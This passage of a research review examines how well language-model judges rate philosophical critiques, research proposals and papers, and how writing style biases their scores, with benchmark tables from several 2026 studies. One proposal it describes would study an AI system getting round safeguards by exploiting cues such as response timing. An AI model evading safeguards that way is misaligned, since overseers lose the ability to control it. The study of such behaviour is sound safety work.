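| Untrained model | No rationale | With chain of thought |
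|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Reasoning lowered the error by 8% for Qwen and by 23% for Opus. Each row compares a model with itself, so neither training nor size can explain the difference. However, the methods weren't perfectly matched, because the chain-of-thought ratings were averages of three samples, which removes some noise, while the Opus rating without a rationale was an average of eight short answers. The evaluation was also small, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives no margins of error for it.

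The choice of model mattered more than the rationale. Opus without a rationale had a much lower error than Qwen with one. The rationale helped Opus more than Qwen, which might also mean that stronger models reason more usefully about philosophy, but two models are too few to establish that.

The researchers then trained an adapter for Qwen on the expert ratings. For each critique, the training target was a bell curve over the ten digits:

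q_k = exp(−(k − m)² / 2s²) / Z

L = −(q₀ log p₀ + q₁ log p₁ + … + q₉ log p₉)

Here q_k is the target probability for digit k, m is the expert's rating on the 0-to-9 scale, s is the width of the curve, and Z is the number that makes the ten targets add up to 1. L is the loss, and p₀ to p₉ are the judge's probabilities for the digits.

Suppose the expert's rating is 6 and the width is 1 (an invented value). The target is then 0.40 for the digit 6, 0.24 each for 5 and 7, and 0.05 each for 4 and 8. A judge that gives one digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 has a loss of 2.81 if its preferred digit is 6, 3.51 if it is 5, and 4.61 if it is 0. The loss is lowest, at 1.42, when the judge's probabilities match the target exactly. Training therefore discourages overconfidence even when the judge picks the right digit, which makes sense because the expert could easily have given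 a slightly different rating.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, with three passes through the training data. All five judges ranked the test critiques better than untrained Qwen did. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained judges often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus and Sonnet both used a full chain of thought and averaged three ratings.

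The comparison with untrained Qwen shows that training helps, because both versions have the same backbone and rate critiques in one pass. The comparison with Opus and Sonnet doesn't separate the effects of training, model and rationale, but it does show that a fairly small judge can approach much more expensive ones on this task.

Three passes through the data turned out to be too few. On one of the splits, the researchers trained another judge for twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343 because they set some aside for validation. The ranking errors on the test critiques were as follows:

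| Language of the critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

After twelve passes, the error in English was 0.0532, less than half that of the untrained model. The judge's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 after three passes to 0.98, which is almost perfect. It also did better on new examples, although a fit this close often means that a model has memorised its training data and will do worse on them. The error is close to the 0.0501 that Opus reached with a chain of thought in the earlier comparison, but the two figures come from different sets of critiques and the longer run covers only one split, so they don't show that the trained judge is as accurate as Opus.

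The researchers conclude that models have more ability to judge such arguments than a prompt brings out. This is a reasonable reading, because a few hundred ratings are far too few to teach a model philosophy. But the judge may also have learned the main rater's habits, which would lower its error without making it better at following arguments. Comparing the trained judge's ratings with those of the other experts who rated some of the same critiques would help separate these explanations.

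### What the trained judge learned about weak critiques

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or below, and untrained Qwen thought highly of many of them:

| Author of the weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
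| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Untrained Qwen may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning, and training may have corrected this. The difference between the two groups may also come from how the critiques were selected. Cooper and colleagues included some model-written critiques because their model judges had wrongly rated them highly, so weak critiques that models rate too highly are likely to be overrepresented. This selection was fairly mild and didn't target Qwen 3.6-27B, so it may explain only part of the difference.

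The fall in ranking error is better evidence of improvement than the disappearance of high scores, because ranking error depends only on the order of the scores. A judge could eliminate high scores by lowering all its scores, and the table doesn't show how the trained judge scored good critiques.

A judge could still rank many pairs correctly merely by recognising a model's prose and marking it down. To test for this, the researchers had the judges rate reworded versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over untrained Qwen, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases that go with good or bad critiques.

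Both the trained and the untrained judge gave the reworded critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. If particular wording had made Qwen overrate weak critiques, rewording them would have changed its scores, so this result also counts against that explanation. But other superficial features can survive a paraphrase. A reworded critique may still raise objections typical of language models, or list several minor points where an expert would develop one. The researchers accept that their test can't rule out cues like these. A better test would compare model-written critiques only with each other, so that recognising the author couldn't help the judge.

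Translation into Mandarin changes a text's surface more than rewording does, and the results were less consistent. The translations generally got ratings similar to the originals', but with more noise, and on two of the five splits the trained judge ranked them less accurately than untrained Qwen did. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. The longer run supports this, since after twelve passes the error in Mandarin was almost as low as in English. But it was a single run on a split where three passes had already helped in Mandarin, so it doesn't show that longer training would fix the two splits where training had hurt.

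### The judge nobody trained

The researchers tested untrained Qwen with and without a rationale, but tested trained Qwen only without one. They didn't use the same ratings to train Qwen as a generative judge, which would write a rationale before rating the critique, so the experiment can't show which kind of judge would be better after training.

The LMCA experts wrote few reasons for their ratings, which makes it harder to train a judge by imitation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written reasons, because it could reward the judge more the closer its final rating is to the expert's. But training only on the ratings might reward the judge for reaching good ratings through bad reasons, as it did in experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues on comparisons of chatbot answers.

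The untrained results don't show which judge would be more accurate after training. A rationale lowered Qwen's error by less than 0.01, while three passes of training lowered it by about 0.035 on the split with published figures. If the two gains added up, a trained generative judge would be slightly better than the discriminative one but use many times the computation. The combined gain might be smaller, since training could teach the judge to recognise, without writing a rationale, the same flaws it would otherwise find by reasoning. But if training also improved the reasoning, the generative judge might gain far more than the untrained comparison suggests.

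## How well judges pick out good research proposals

A research proposal is an argument that a study would be sound and worth doing. Nobody can be sure the argument is right until someone has done the study, and often not even then. So researchers test judges of proposals against experts' opinions, or against what happened to the finished paper.

### Building TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. One of the proposals concerns tests in which an AI system tries to get round safeguards. The system may notice things the testers never told it, such as how long responses take, and the study would measure whether this helps it get round them. A judge has to decide whether this study would be a better use of a few months than another.

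The work started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Because one model wrote all 135, a judge can't do well by recognising the author, though it might with the critiques in LMCA.

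Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety did the rating. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own and reported how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion, so one rater talking another round couldn't raise the agreement. The table shows how often the other pair agreed about two proposals written for the same question:

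| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing between proposals by coin flip would agree about 50% of the time, so most of these preferences reflect little that another expert would share. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only among researchers who were strongly confident afterwards, and that result is based on about 60 comparisons.

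In the recorded discussions, about a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one of them didn't know the earlier work. Careful reading and conversation can fix these. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and 21% from differences in how the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility.

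For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

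They estimate that experts agree with these answers 77% of the time. For many pairs of proposals, nobody else had scored both, so they drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the first researcher's discussion pair and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

As with the debate speeches, a perfect judge could agree with the benchmark more often than the experts agree with each other. If the benchmark's answers and the other researchers' scores were each right 87% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree on about 77% of pairs, but a perfect judge would agree with the benchmark on 87%. The 77% was also measured on pairs chosen because someone was sure about them, and the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to a colleague.

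### Models on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, using only prompts. The models could reason at length before giving the probability that one proposal was better. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Even the 60% is uncertain, because the margin of error is about ten points. If 19 models had each guessed once on every pair, the best would typically have scored about 60%. Averaging each model's results over two prompts and both orders of the proposals makes a score that high less likely by chance. With longer reasoning, Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. These runs all use the same small set of pairs, so they are only modest evidence that Fable 5 has some skill and that reasoning helps.

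Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same setup, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right, where guessing would get nine. The scoring guide told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw this guide too, but 42% of their justifications on same-question pairs relied on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

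Some of the models' shortfall is therefore a failure to follow the guide, which better prompts might fix. However, a less favourable possible explanation for the 69% is that the judge knows which topics safety researchers like. This knowledge can help when two proposals answer different questions, but it is much less useful when both address the same question.

Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often justified their choices with crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher favoured. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 points.

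Models may be much better at choosing experiments when they can see results along the way. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. The model could correct a poor choice after seeing the outcome, which a judge of proposals cannot do.

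### Spotting flawed designs

It should be easier to tell whether a study could work than whether it is worth doing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the first kind of judgment with 1,099 proposals taken from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results. Ho and colleagues labelled a proposal sound if the conference reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of 3 or more, labelled it flawed if the average was 2 or less, and dropped the rest.

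Twelve untrained models wrote a detailed justification and then a verdict. In a second run, a stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the percentage of proposals that some of the models approved:

| Model | Flawed, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Flawed, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
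| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |

Ho and colleagues call the first result an optimism bias. The strict prompt removed most of it but also made the models reject most of the sound proposals. On average, the models approved sound proposals 18 points more often than flawed ones with the standard prompt and 16 points more often with the strict one. The strict prompt therefore mostly lowered approval of both kinds without making the models better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with its gap widening from 25 points to 39.

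The conference reviewers had seen the results, so they may have marked a paper down for problems that nobody could have spotted in the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound, and 65.3% of those in the same set that were unsound according to the reviewers' labels. But only one expert judged each proposal, so there is no estimate of how often two experts would agree, which could have served as a ceiling for the models.

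Ho and colleagues also checked for leakage, meaning that a model had already seen the paper or its reviews. On 2026 submissions, models trained on earlier data still approved 77% of flawed proposals. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one point. As a check on superficial features, they tried simple rules based on a proposal's length or number of experiments. These rules rejected too many sound proposals, whereas the models approved too many flawed ones.

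GPT-5.4 does respond to a proposal's content. When researchers planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It has difficulty with subtler flaws.

### Training on journals' decisions

None of the judges so far were trained for the task. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained theirs on records of which journals published which articles. They sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. They reduced each article to a pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. The judge reads the pitch and has to name the tier of the journal that published the article. The tiers are equally common in the tests, so random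 guessing is right 25% of the time.

The trained judges are discriminative because they output the tier as a single token, without reasoning first. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples.

In psychology the best trained judge named the right tier 85.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29.5% for GPT-5.5 reasoning at length. The lowest score for a field's best trained judge was 55.0%, in public administration. Gong and colleagues compared judges with people only in management, where they recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

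| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 untrained reasoning models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of those models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Model trained to reason before its verdict | 40.3% |
| Four models trained to give the tier at once | 55.0–59.2% |

(The majority vote leaves out 31 of the 120 pitches because the votes tied.)

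Many of the untrained models' errors concern where one tier ends and the next begins, so the models may be better at judging ideas than these figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the "limited" tier. A judge that misplaces the boundaries between tiers could score badly even if it ranked every pitch correctly.

The untrained models did far better when they had to pick the stronger of two pitches, where guessing gets 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before training and 84.3% after it. The gap on the four-tier task was much larger, but this eight-point gain is a better measure of how much training helps a judge tell which idea is stronger, because it compares a model with itself.

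### Soundness and importance in finished papers

Automated peer review gives a judge more information than a proposal would, because a paper includes its results. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance conferences. GPT-4o wrote a report on each paper, recommended a decision, and scored the paper overall and on originality, significance, correctness and exposition. The researchers then checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years.

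Of the 276 papers, 18 (6.5%) were published. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but cannot judge its importance.

Eighteen published papers are too few to support that conclusion. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 and found the same pattern, with a coefficient of 0.68 for correctness and 0.39 for significance. Each has a standard error of about 0.29, which is too large to establish that one predicts publication better than the other. The results also depended on the prompt. When GPT-4o first read a published guide for referees, its correctness score still predicted publication, but its exposition and overall scores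 no longer did.

The finding about correctness can be consistent with SoundnessBench, where GPT-4o approved 94.5% of the flawed proposals. For the correctness finding, GPT-4o had whole papers to read, and a small difference in its average scores can be informative even if it would approve nearly everything when asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-4o's training data end before any of the papers was published, and when asked, the model could not give the publication status of 90% of them. Its input included the authors' names, but the association remained after Lu and colleagues controlled for the authors' schools, publication records and editorial posts. They did not compare papers on the same topic.

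### Unwritten standards or journals' habits?

Gong and colleagues argue that a field's standards are largely tacit. Editors apply them without being able to write them down, so a model can learn them from thousands of decisions but not by reasoning from a list of criteria. Their best evidence is the model in the table that they trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It learned from the same kind of publication record as the judges that answered at once, but did much worse. Reasoning didn't help untrained models either. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% when it reasoned at length and 32.3% when it didn't.

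The reinforcement-learning result comes from one training setup in one field. Direct training shows the model the right tier for every example, whereas reinforcement learning only rewards or penalises the answers the model tries. The 40.3% could therefore reflect a weak training method rather than a limit on reasoning. And if untrained models can order three quarters of the pairs correctly, much of the standard is already available to them.

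The other possibility is that the trained judges learned what journals accept, which depends only partly on quality. If the top psychology journals favour certain subjects, a judge could often predict a proposal's journal tier from its subject alone. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have done well if surface cues were enough. But a cue only helps a judge that has learned which tier it goes with, and untrained models have had no chance to learn that.

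The 85.5% in psychology is suspiciously high. The pitch omits the methods and results, which reviewers presumably care about, and Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.17). It would be surprising if the merit of the idea alone determined the journal's tier so closely.

Their other tests fit either explanation. When they cut the management pitches to short statements, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had depended heavily on the longer text. A judge trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The trained GPT-4.1 averaged only 37.9% in the seven fields it hadn't trained on. Either quality standards or fashions in topics could differ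 enough between fields and periods to explain these results. None of these tests compares pitches on the same topic. Leakage is a smaller worry, since all the test articles appeared after June 2025 and none was in the training set.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, came closer to ruling out journals' habits as an explanation for judges' accuracy. Their judges read biomedical abstracts and had to pick out articles that at least three experts had recommended on a review site. The articles without recommendations came from the same journal issues. Training raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 64.6% to 84.0%, while GPT-5 reached at most 71.9% with examples in its prompt. PubMedBERT, a much smaller discriminative model, reached 80.8% after training.

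The matching was incomplete because Wu and colleagues took no unrecommended articles from *Nature*, *Science* and several other broad journals. If recommended articles from those journals stayed in the test, a judge might score higher by recognising the style of their abstracts. Experts may also recommend articles partly because the topic is popular. When the judges had to sort recommended articles into three grades, the best of the trained judges was right only 46.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

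Both explanations are probably partly true, and how much the difference matters depends on what the judge is used for. A judge that has learned a journal's habits can help an editor predict which submissions the journal will accept, but it would be a poor choice for a funder looking for good ideas that journals have tended to overlook.

Most of this evidence compares trained judges that answer at once with untrained judges that reason first, so it shows the value of training more than the value of either way of judging. The reinforcement-learning test in management is the only one in which both kinds of judge were trained, but their training methods differed. TASTE, SoundnessBench and the finance study tested no trained judges.

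## How writing style affects a judge's scores

A judge trained on journals' decisions may learn to recognise popular subjects instead of good ideas. A judge can also have a style bias, which means that wording, length, format or tone changes its score when the reasoning stays the same.

A Polish legal exam gives an idea of what is at stake. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models sit the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis:

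| Writer | Language (of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o | Substance (of 90), committee | Substance, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 8 | 23 | 82 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 77 |

The committee gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. The examiners said GPT-4.1's text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Karp and colleagues conclude that the automated examiner overvalued style and length.

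That may be true, but the marks don't establish it. The committee found Bielik's judgment so terse that it was incomprehensible, and GPT-4o still gave it 77 for substance. Polished writing can hardly explain that mark. GPT-4o may instead have been unable to apply Polish procurement law. There were also only three texts, and the committee knew that models had written them.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish errors from biases. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess a text's quality. It shows a bias when something irrelevant to quality systematically shifts its verdicts. Telling the two apart requires showing the judge the same reasoning in different styles.

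### How style gets into the scores

A judge can pick up a style bias from training texts in which style and quality go together. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a finding that the longer answer is the preferred one in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. Five invented pairs show what a judge can learn from such data:

| Pair | Words in the preferred answer | Words in the other answer | Is the longer answer preferred? |
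|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 180 | yes |
| 2 | 240 | 150 | yes |
| 3 | 120 | 260 | no |
| 4 | 400 | 220 | yes |
| 5 | 90 | 170 | no |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would be right on three of the five pairs. If the judge has no other way to tell these answers apart, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when it gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, which takes a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the judge later gives a shorter answer 0.2 points more for better reasoning, the longer answer still wins by 0.21 points because of its length.

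The labels don't show whether the longer answers won because they contained more useful information or because their length impressed the labellers. Wang and colleagues add that trained judges turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. The critiques in LMCA carry a similar risk, since the long ones its researchers wrote are almost always strong.

Judges with no training for the task have style biases too, so some of the bias must come from the backbone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models acquire these preferences in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Their experiments can't confirm this because they used chatbots. Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences after pretraining, so the bias could come from either stage.

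A judge might also favour text that resembles its own, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model's own texts may be better. Suppose judge A gives A's texts an average of 0.70 and B's texts 0.50, while judge B gives them 0.65 and 0.50. Judge A scores its own texts 0.20 higher than B's, but judge B also scores A's texts 0.15 higher than its own. At most 0.05 of the gap looks like self-preference, and even that could come from judge B scoring A's texts too low. Expert ratings of the same texts would help to tell these explanations apart.

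The Polish exam shows no sign of self-preference, since GPT-4o scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two points lower than it scored Claude, but one such comparison is very weak evidence. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review a verdict and told it either that the verdict was its own or that another model had reached it. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two labels. This tests only the effect of the label, so a judge could pass and still favour prose like its own.

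Finally, a test set can make a judge look more or less biased than it is if other judges helped select the texts. Cooper and colleagues included some weak critiques because models had overrated them, which makes models look worse. Selection probably has the opposite effect in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark.

### Keeping the reasoning and rewriting the surface

The benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of chatbot answers that people have compared. For each stylistic feature, such as length or a confident tone, a model rewrites both answers. It removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, and tries to leave everything else alone. The researchers then count how many of the judge's correct verdicts become wrong:

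flip rate = (verdicts that were right and became wrong) / (verdicts that were right)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and then gets 16 of those 80 wrong after the rewriting, the flip rate is 20%. Pairs that the judge got wrong before the rewriting don't count, so a judge with little knowledge isn't penalised twice.

The flip rate can exaggerate bias, because some verdicts on close pairs will change after any rewriting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a flip rate of 10.2%, with 384 verdicts going from right to wrong. But 291 went from wrong to right, so the rewriting lowered its accuracy by only about two points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

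The selection of pairs works in the opposite direction. For most kinds of pair, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had preferred. They kept 291 of the 500 pairs for length. This selection removes pairs in which the rewriting changed the quality of the answers. It also removes pairs in which the style misled Gemini, which may well be the pairs most likely to mislead other judges.

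Rewriting answers can also test which features raise a particular judge's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which features made a discriminative judge score one answer above another. A prediction passed if adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score.

In 50 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter judge seemed to reward six writing habits without good reason. Six rewrites of an answer illustrate them. The question is about a model whose accuracy should be around 70%, and the plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." One rewrite repeats the point in other words, and another changes "can" to "should". The other four use more formal words, restate details from the question, mention related measures of performance, or add a confidence range.

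These examples show how hard it is to change only the style. The padding adds no information, but the confidence range is a new claim, and nothing in the question supports its figures. A judge that scored that version differently would be responding partly to its content.

### RM-Bench's grid of styles

RM-Bench, which earlier sections used as a general test of judges, was designed with style in mind. Wang and colleagues describe how it works. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. Both answers exist in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine comparisons:

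| Better answer | Worse answer is short | Worse answer is detailed and plain | Worse answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed and plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy comparisons, the better answer is also written in a more elaborate style, so a judge that favors elaborate writing picks it because of its style. In the Hard comparisons, the worse answer is the more elaborate one, and the same preference leads the judge to pick it. In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.

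Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a better answer, 0 for a worse one, and a bonus of 0.7 for each step up in style, from short to detailed plain to formatted. A short better answer then scores 1, which beats a worse answer that is detailed and plain (0.7) but loses to a worse one that is formatted (1.4). This judge gets every Easy and Normal comparison right and two of the three Hard ones. With a bonus above 1, it would get all the Hard comparisons wrong and still score 67% overall.

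The average can therefore hide a strong bias. A discriminative judge that Wang and colleagues built from Gemma 2 9B averaged 66.9%, but it scored 87.6% on Easy comparisons, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where random guessing would score about 50%. The RM-Bench scores in earlier sections are also averages.

One limitation of the grid is that shortening an answer can remove useful explanation as well as padding, so some of the preference for detailed answers may be reasonable.

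### Research ideas in different styles

Style bias can do more harm when a judge scores research proposals, because the scores may decide which ideas get money and time. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias using 600 ideas taken from papers at two machine-learning conferences. A model rewrote each idea in several styles, including verbose, overconfident and grand-vision styles. It also wrote versions with different substance, such as a hollow version without the supporting detail and a flawed version with a logical mistake.

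Their style bias index is the average absolute difference between the scores a judge gives to a restyled idea and to a plain paraphrase of it. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a third version from both, but this cancels out.) An index of 0 means style made no difference. Because the index ignores the direction of each change, random variation in the scores also raises it.

Ji and colleagues compared remedies on a single small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, which started with an index of 0.639. Prompting it to consider the influence of style before scoring raised the index to 0.746. They then trained a separate model, the style extractor, to name a text's style, estimate how far it departs from neutral prose, and advise the judge on what to discount. This advice lowered the index to 0.380. Advice from a large model without this training raised it to 1.279, apparently because the judge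 overcorrected.

The study's main comparison covers six judges, and the remedies didn't work the same way for all of them. These figures for the four general-purpose judges average the study's three settings, in which the judge saw no literature, papers from the same field, or papers close to the idea:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Told to consider style | With the trained extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
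| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.746 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 | 0.785 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.462 | 0.506 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.501 |

Telling the judges to consider style made two of them worse and two better. The extractor helped the two most biased judges but raised the bias index of the other two.

A useless judge can also have a low index, since one that gives every idea the same score has an index of 0. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this when given papers from the same field. Its index was 0.078, but it never gave the version with better substance the higher score.

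Ji and colleagues therefore also measured how often a judge scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one. With the extractor, Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from about 46% to 88%. Its index may have risen because the judge started using more of the scale. The extractor probably helped this judge more than the index suggests, though it did so by helping it recognise substance.

People checked a sample of the rewrites and found that about 93% preserved the substance and about 90% were of the same quality. The rates were lowest, at 87.5% and 82.5%, for rewrites that combined several kinds of hype. Some of the measured bias therefore comes from judges fairly giving a changed idea a different score.

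Modest changes in score can alter which ideas a judge selects. Restyling changed 4.6% of the top five places and 15.9% of the top 30. If a funder paid for the top 30 projects, about five of its choices would depend on the writing.

### When cleaning up the style doesn't help

Style doesn't explain all of a judge's failures. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 answers from high-school students' mathematics exams. The models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and reasoned through the steps before giving a mark. Gemini 3 Pro matched an expert's mark on 37.7% of the answers and missed it by at least two marks on 28.7%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched the expert's and none was off by two or more.

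The same models were more accurate when grading solutions to the same problems written by language models imitating students. Gemini gave the same mark as the expert on 67.6% of these solutions and differed by two or more marks on 12.8%. The higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the judges favoured the model-written solutions.

One possible reason is that students write untidily. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 student answers on which the judge had been at least two marks off and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping the logic. The judge was still at least two marks off on 64 of them (88.9%) and gave exactly the right mark on only two. Because the judge had misjudged all 72 the first time, its marks on a few might have improved on a second marking even without the rewriting.

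A closer look at 64 of Gemini's serious misjudgements suggests that most came from differences in marking standards rather than from presentation. In 26 cases, Gemini deducted a different amount for a mistake than the expert did, often giving partial credit for missing logic. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the argument. Skipped steps or unusual formatting led to the remaining 18.

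Mao and colleagues argue that students' mistakes are more varied than models' and less familiar to the judge. They measured how well a language model could predict the next step in a faulty passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, students' steps scored 0.11 and models' steps 0.33. Rewriting the students' steps in a standard style lowered their score to 0.06, so standardizing the wording didn't make the reasoning more predictable.

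The experiment tests whether poor presentation makes a judge misread sound work, but not whether good presentation makes it accept bad work, which is the greater worry with fluent models. The conceptual judge trained on LMCA raises a similar question, because paraphrasing the critiques hardly changed its scores.

### Discriminative and generative judges on the same rewrites

One might expect a generative judge to resist style better, since it can write down what each answer claims before choosing. Zhou and colleagues put both kinds of judge through the same rewrites. The table shows the flip rates of four of them. The last column averages the nine kinds of rewrite that apply to both forms:

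| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations | Nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generative, untrained | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative, untrained | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 20.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, generative, untrained | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, discriminative, built on Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 11.4% |

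The last two judges share a backbone, and writing style swayed the discriminative one much less. But its developers had trained it on 26 million curated comparisons, while the generative one had only a prompt. The difference shows the value of good training data and is little evidence that discriminative judges are harder to sway than generative ones in general.

Zhou and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They trained a discriminative judge and a generative judge from Qwen2.5-7B, without any data aimed at style. The discriminative judge had a flip rate of 33.3% and the generative judge 20.7%. When they trained new versions with examples meant to reduce the bias, the rates fell to 12.2% and 10.8%, which narrowed the gap from 12.6 percentage points to 1.4.

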